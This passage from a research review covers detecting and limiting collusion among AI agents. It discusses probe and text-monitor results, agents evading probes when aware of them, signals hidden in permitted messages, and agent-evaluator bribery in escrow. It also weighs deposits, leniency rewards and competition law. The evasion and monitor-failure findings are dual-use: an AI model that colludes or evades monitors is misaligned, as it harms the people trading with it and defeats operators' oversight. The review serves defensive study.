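The best method differed between models and tasks, and an operator would not know in advance which to use. The blackjack result is still notable because text monitors did badly there. Claude Sonnet, given examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of the 20 collusive games.

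A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most collusive runs when few false alarms are allowed. On the new tasks, the best method for Llama caught 38% of collusive runs when Rose and colleagues allowed a 1% false-alarm rate. If 10 of 10,000 runs were collusive, that method would catch about four of them and wrongly flag about 100 honest runs. The 1% rate is itself uncertain because the test had at most 36 honest runs, and one false alarm in 36 is a rate of 2.8%.

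### Whether the probe detects a decision

Every colluder in the committee runs had been told to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore identify colluders just by recognising the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused. It also let some agents decide for themselves whether to collude, and trained a "decision probe" to distinguish those that joined from those that refused. All figures except those in the last row are AUROC.

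| Test | Rose and colleagues' recipe | Probe also trained on refusers | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Same, with the instruction removed | – | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice: joiners against refusers | – | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught before the vote at 1% false alarms | 6% | 86% | 19–45% |

The original method could not distinguish colluders from refusers. The second probe could, but the refusers' prompts also contained a note that they had declined. After Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages, most of the difference disappeared. The decision probe kept more of its accuracy, so the activations seem to contain some trace of the choice itself. However, the decision probe detected 45% of attempts only after further training on honest agents.

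Testing a detector after the vote can also inflate its results. A rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option scores 0.990 at that point, but it is useless before the vote, when an operator could still intervene. Reading the public discussion is also not enough, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the target option before the vote.

A probe that recognises instructions could still help an operator who cannot see those instructions, for example when firm A secretly tells its purchasing agent to keep bids low. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, without mentioning it in any prompt. The second probe separated the resulting agents from honest ones almost perfectly (0.995), but at its usual threshold it also flagged 21–28% of honest runs. The decision probe flagged no honest runs but caught only 14% of collusive ones.

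The evidence is weakest for collusion that nobody requested. Rose and colleagues' five detection methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73 on Shi, Zhang and Yang's reviewing task. Rose and colleagues found open talk of collusion in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, whereas Mohsin and Rahman report that a simple word-based classifier reached 0.89 on data from the same task. The results may differ because Rose and colleagues checked the agents' justifications and reflections, while Mohsin and Rahman attribute their result to open statements in the channel between agents.

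Agents may also learn to evade a probe. In Mohsin and Rahman's test, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71% when agents knew about the monitor, and to 55% when colluders were told to avoid it.

All these methods need access to every agent's activations. A company that runs its own open-weight models has this access, and an AI provider can monitor the models it hosts. A marketplace where firms bring their own agents usually doesn't have it, and firms that profit from a cartel have little reason to grant it.

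### Limiting what a coalition can gain

Removing one of the conditions that harmful coalitions need can prevent them without detecting every one. The most direct approach is to remove what members gain by acting together. Many rules stop a single agent from cheating but fail against two working together.

*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payment and trading systems for AI agents, describes a typical arrangement in which a requester locks the payment in escrow, a provider does the work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money. Leaving out the evaluator's fixed fee, suppose the work is worth 130 to the requester, costs the provider 70 and is priced at 100.

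| | Provider | Evaluator | Requester | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work, honest evaluator | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Worthless work, honest evaluator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worthless work, evaluator bribed with 35 | 65 | 35 | −100 | 0 |

The provider gains nothing by cheating alone, because the evaluator rejects the work and the requester gets its money back. The evaluator gains nothing by approving worthless work unless someone pays it. If they collude, they gain a combined 70 more than they would from honest work, and the requester ends up 130 worse off.

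Deposits can remove this gain. Suppose an independent check catches worthless work with probability q, after which the requester gets a refund and the pair forfeits a deposit D. Cheating earns the pair 100 − q(100 + D) on average, so it is unprofitable if

q(100 + D) ≥ 70.

A deposit of 40 is enough if the check catches half of all cheating, but if it catches a tenth, the deposit must be 600, which many honest providers could not afford. The checker must also stay out of the coalition.

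Sun and colleagues assess 17 kinds of requirement, including collusion resistance, which they define as a limit on the extra gain from a coordinated deviation. In the escrow example, that gain is 70 without a deposit. Their ratings of a related safeguard, a guarantee against accepting bad work, suggest that such coalitions have room to operate. Seven of the 12 systems they reviewed provide this guarantee only in part or under extra assumptions, and the other five do not establish it.

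Some systems limit a different form of manipulation, in which one party poses as many. In Kleros, a service that resolves disputes with paid jurors, a juror's chance of being selected is proportional to the money they have staked. Splitting a stake among several identities therefore brings no extra influence. But this does not stop two separate jurors from colluding on a verdict.

Choosing the evaluator at random after the work is delivered makes bribery harder. In the example, a provider that has bribed a share p of the pool expects to earn 100p from worthless work, before paying the bribes, and 30 from good work. With 20 evaluators, it would have to bribe at least seven for worthless work to earn more. This protection is weaker if the evaluators are copies of one model, because an offer that persuades one may persuade them all. Sharing a model also weakens panels that decide by majority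 vote. If each of three evaluators wrongly approves bad work 10% of the time, a majority does so 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, and 10% of the time when they always make the same errors.

### Communication and side payments

Closing or logging private channels makes it harder for agents to agree on a plan. In Nakamura and colleagues' test, a monitor that read the private channel and warned the other agents greatly reduced the coalition's advantage. But agents can hide signals in permitted messages, and Rose and colleagues cite experiments in which rewording the messages did not reliably remove the signals. Sellers can also coordinate without messages by responding to each other's prices. Hiding rivals' prices would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for an honest seller to compete.

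Banning side payments stops some coalitions but makes others more wasteful, such as a bidding ring whose members take turns winning instead of paying each other. Agents can also exchange favours instead of money, such as approving each other's work. Hiding from a provider which evaluator will judge its work is more effective, because the provider then does not know whom to pay.

### Breaking the enforcement of an agreement

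Replacing partners or wiping their memories can break the repeated interactions that sustain a coalition. But wiping memories also erases useful experience, and collusion can return if the rewards that caused it remain.

Competition authorities often offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses. An operator could similarly reward an agent, or its principal, for reporting a coalition. In the earlier market with three sellers, each earns 0.083 a round in the cartel and 0.0625 under competition. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the cartel forever is worth 0.83, while cheating once and then competing forever is worth 0.67. A reward above 0.16, about two rounds of cartel profit, would make it worthwhile to cheat and report. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward must exceed 24 rounds of cartel profit. Agents that trade quickly discount little between rounds, so they may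 need much larger rewards, which could encourage false reports or cartels formed only to collect the reward.

Reports also need somewhere to go, and some agents in the Hugging Face attack saw no way to alert a human.

*Institutional AI* proposes public governance graphs, which set out what agents may do and what happens if they break the rules. According to Rose and colleagues, its test in a market where sellers choose quantities showed that forbidding collusion was not enough to prevent it when agents were under pressure to optimise. This fits the theory, since a rule without a penalty leaves the cartel's profit unchanged.

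In the three-seller market, a member of the cartel earns 0.021 more per round than under competition. To deter collusion, the expected fine per round must exceed that amount, so if the operator detects the cartel in 10% of rounds, each fine must exceed 0.21. The fine must also fall on the firm rather than on its agent.

### Helping outsiders respond

An outsider can limit the damage if it can detect a problem and act on it. In the escrow example, the requester could have a few days to challenge an approval before the money is released. Evidence matters only if it can change the payment, and Sun and colleagues found workflows in which valid evidence about the work had no effect on the payment step.

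Giving outsiders more information can also help the colluders. If a marketplace publishes every seller's sales, buyers can spot a suspicious fall in supply, but cartel members can also see who has exceeded a quota. One solution is to give detailed records to an auditor and publish only delayed totals. The auditor must be independent enough, and have enough staff or software, to use the detailed records.

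### What competition law covers

Competition law gives outsiders another way to respond, but it usually applies only when firms coordinate. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and also concerted practices, which include some coordination short of an agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors state that a firm remains liable for illegal pricing by its algorithm. If the agents of A and B agree on the €8 ceiling, neither firm can escape liability just because software made the deal.

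In 2025, two US states restricted the use of algorithms to coordinate prices. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends, and makes lawsuits harder to dismiss at an early stage. New York restricted software that coordinates residential rents among landlords.

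These laws mainly address firms that use common software or data. They do little about separate agents that learn not to undercut each other, because a court may find that no agreement exists.

### The cost of blocking useful groups

Measures against harmful groups can also stop useful ones. Buyers A and B gain €1,100 after storage costs by pooling their orders, but if they form a cartel, the supplier loses €3,200. If an operator ignores the cartel members' gains, banning all private contact between buyers is worthwhile only if more than about 26% of the groups the ban prevents are cartels. Nobody yet knows that share for AI agents.

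Automatic detectors also mistake honest coordination for collusion. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, and found that it flagged 88% of colluders but also 76% of agents that were coordinating honestly in private. The decision probe's worst false alarms also involved honest coordinators. An operator that shut down every flagged group would lose much legitimate teamwork, including agents warning each other about a fraudulent supplier or a faulty tool.

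Rules that protect outsiders directly can avoid some of this loss. In the earlier auction, three agents valued an item at 10, 8 and 3, and a ring cut the seller's revenue from 8 to 3. Suppose the seller instead charges a fixed price of 7 and tosses a coin if two agents want the item. The top two agents then gain a combined 2 on average. If the agent with value 8 agrees to step aside, they gain 3, and the seller still receives 7. The seller gives up 1 compared with a competitive auction and must know roughly what the item is worth, but the two agents can now coordinate without harming anyone.

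Logged channels offer a similar compromise when the operator cannot set the price. Buyers could use them to pool orders and share warnings, while an auditor could check the logs for agreements on maximum bids. Firms would have to trust the auditor with their plans, and agents determined to collude might move to an unlogged channel.
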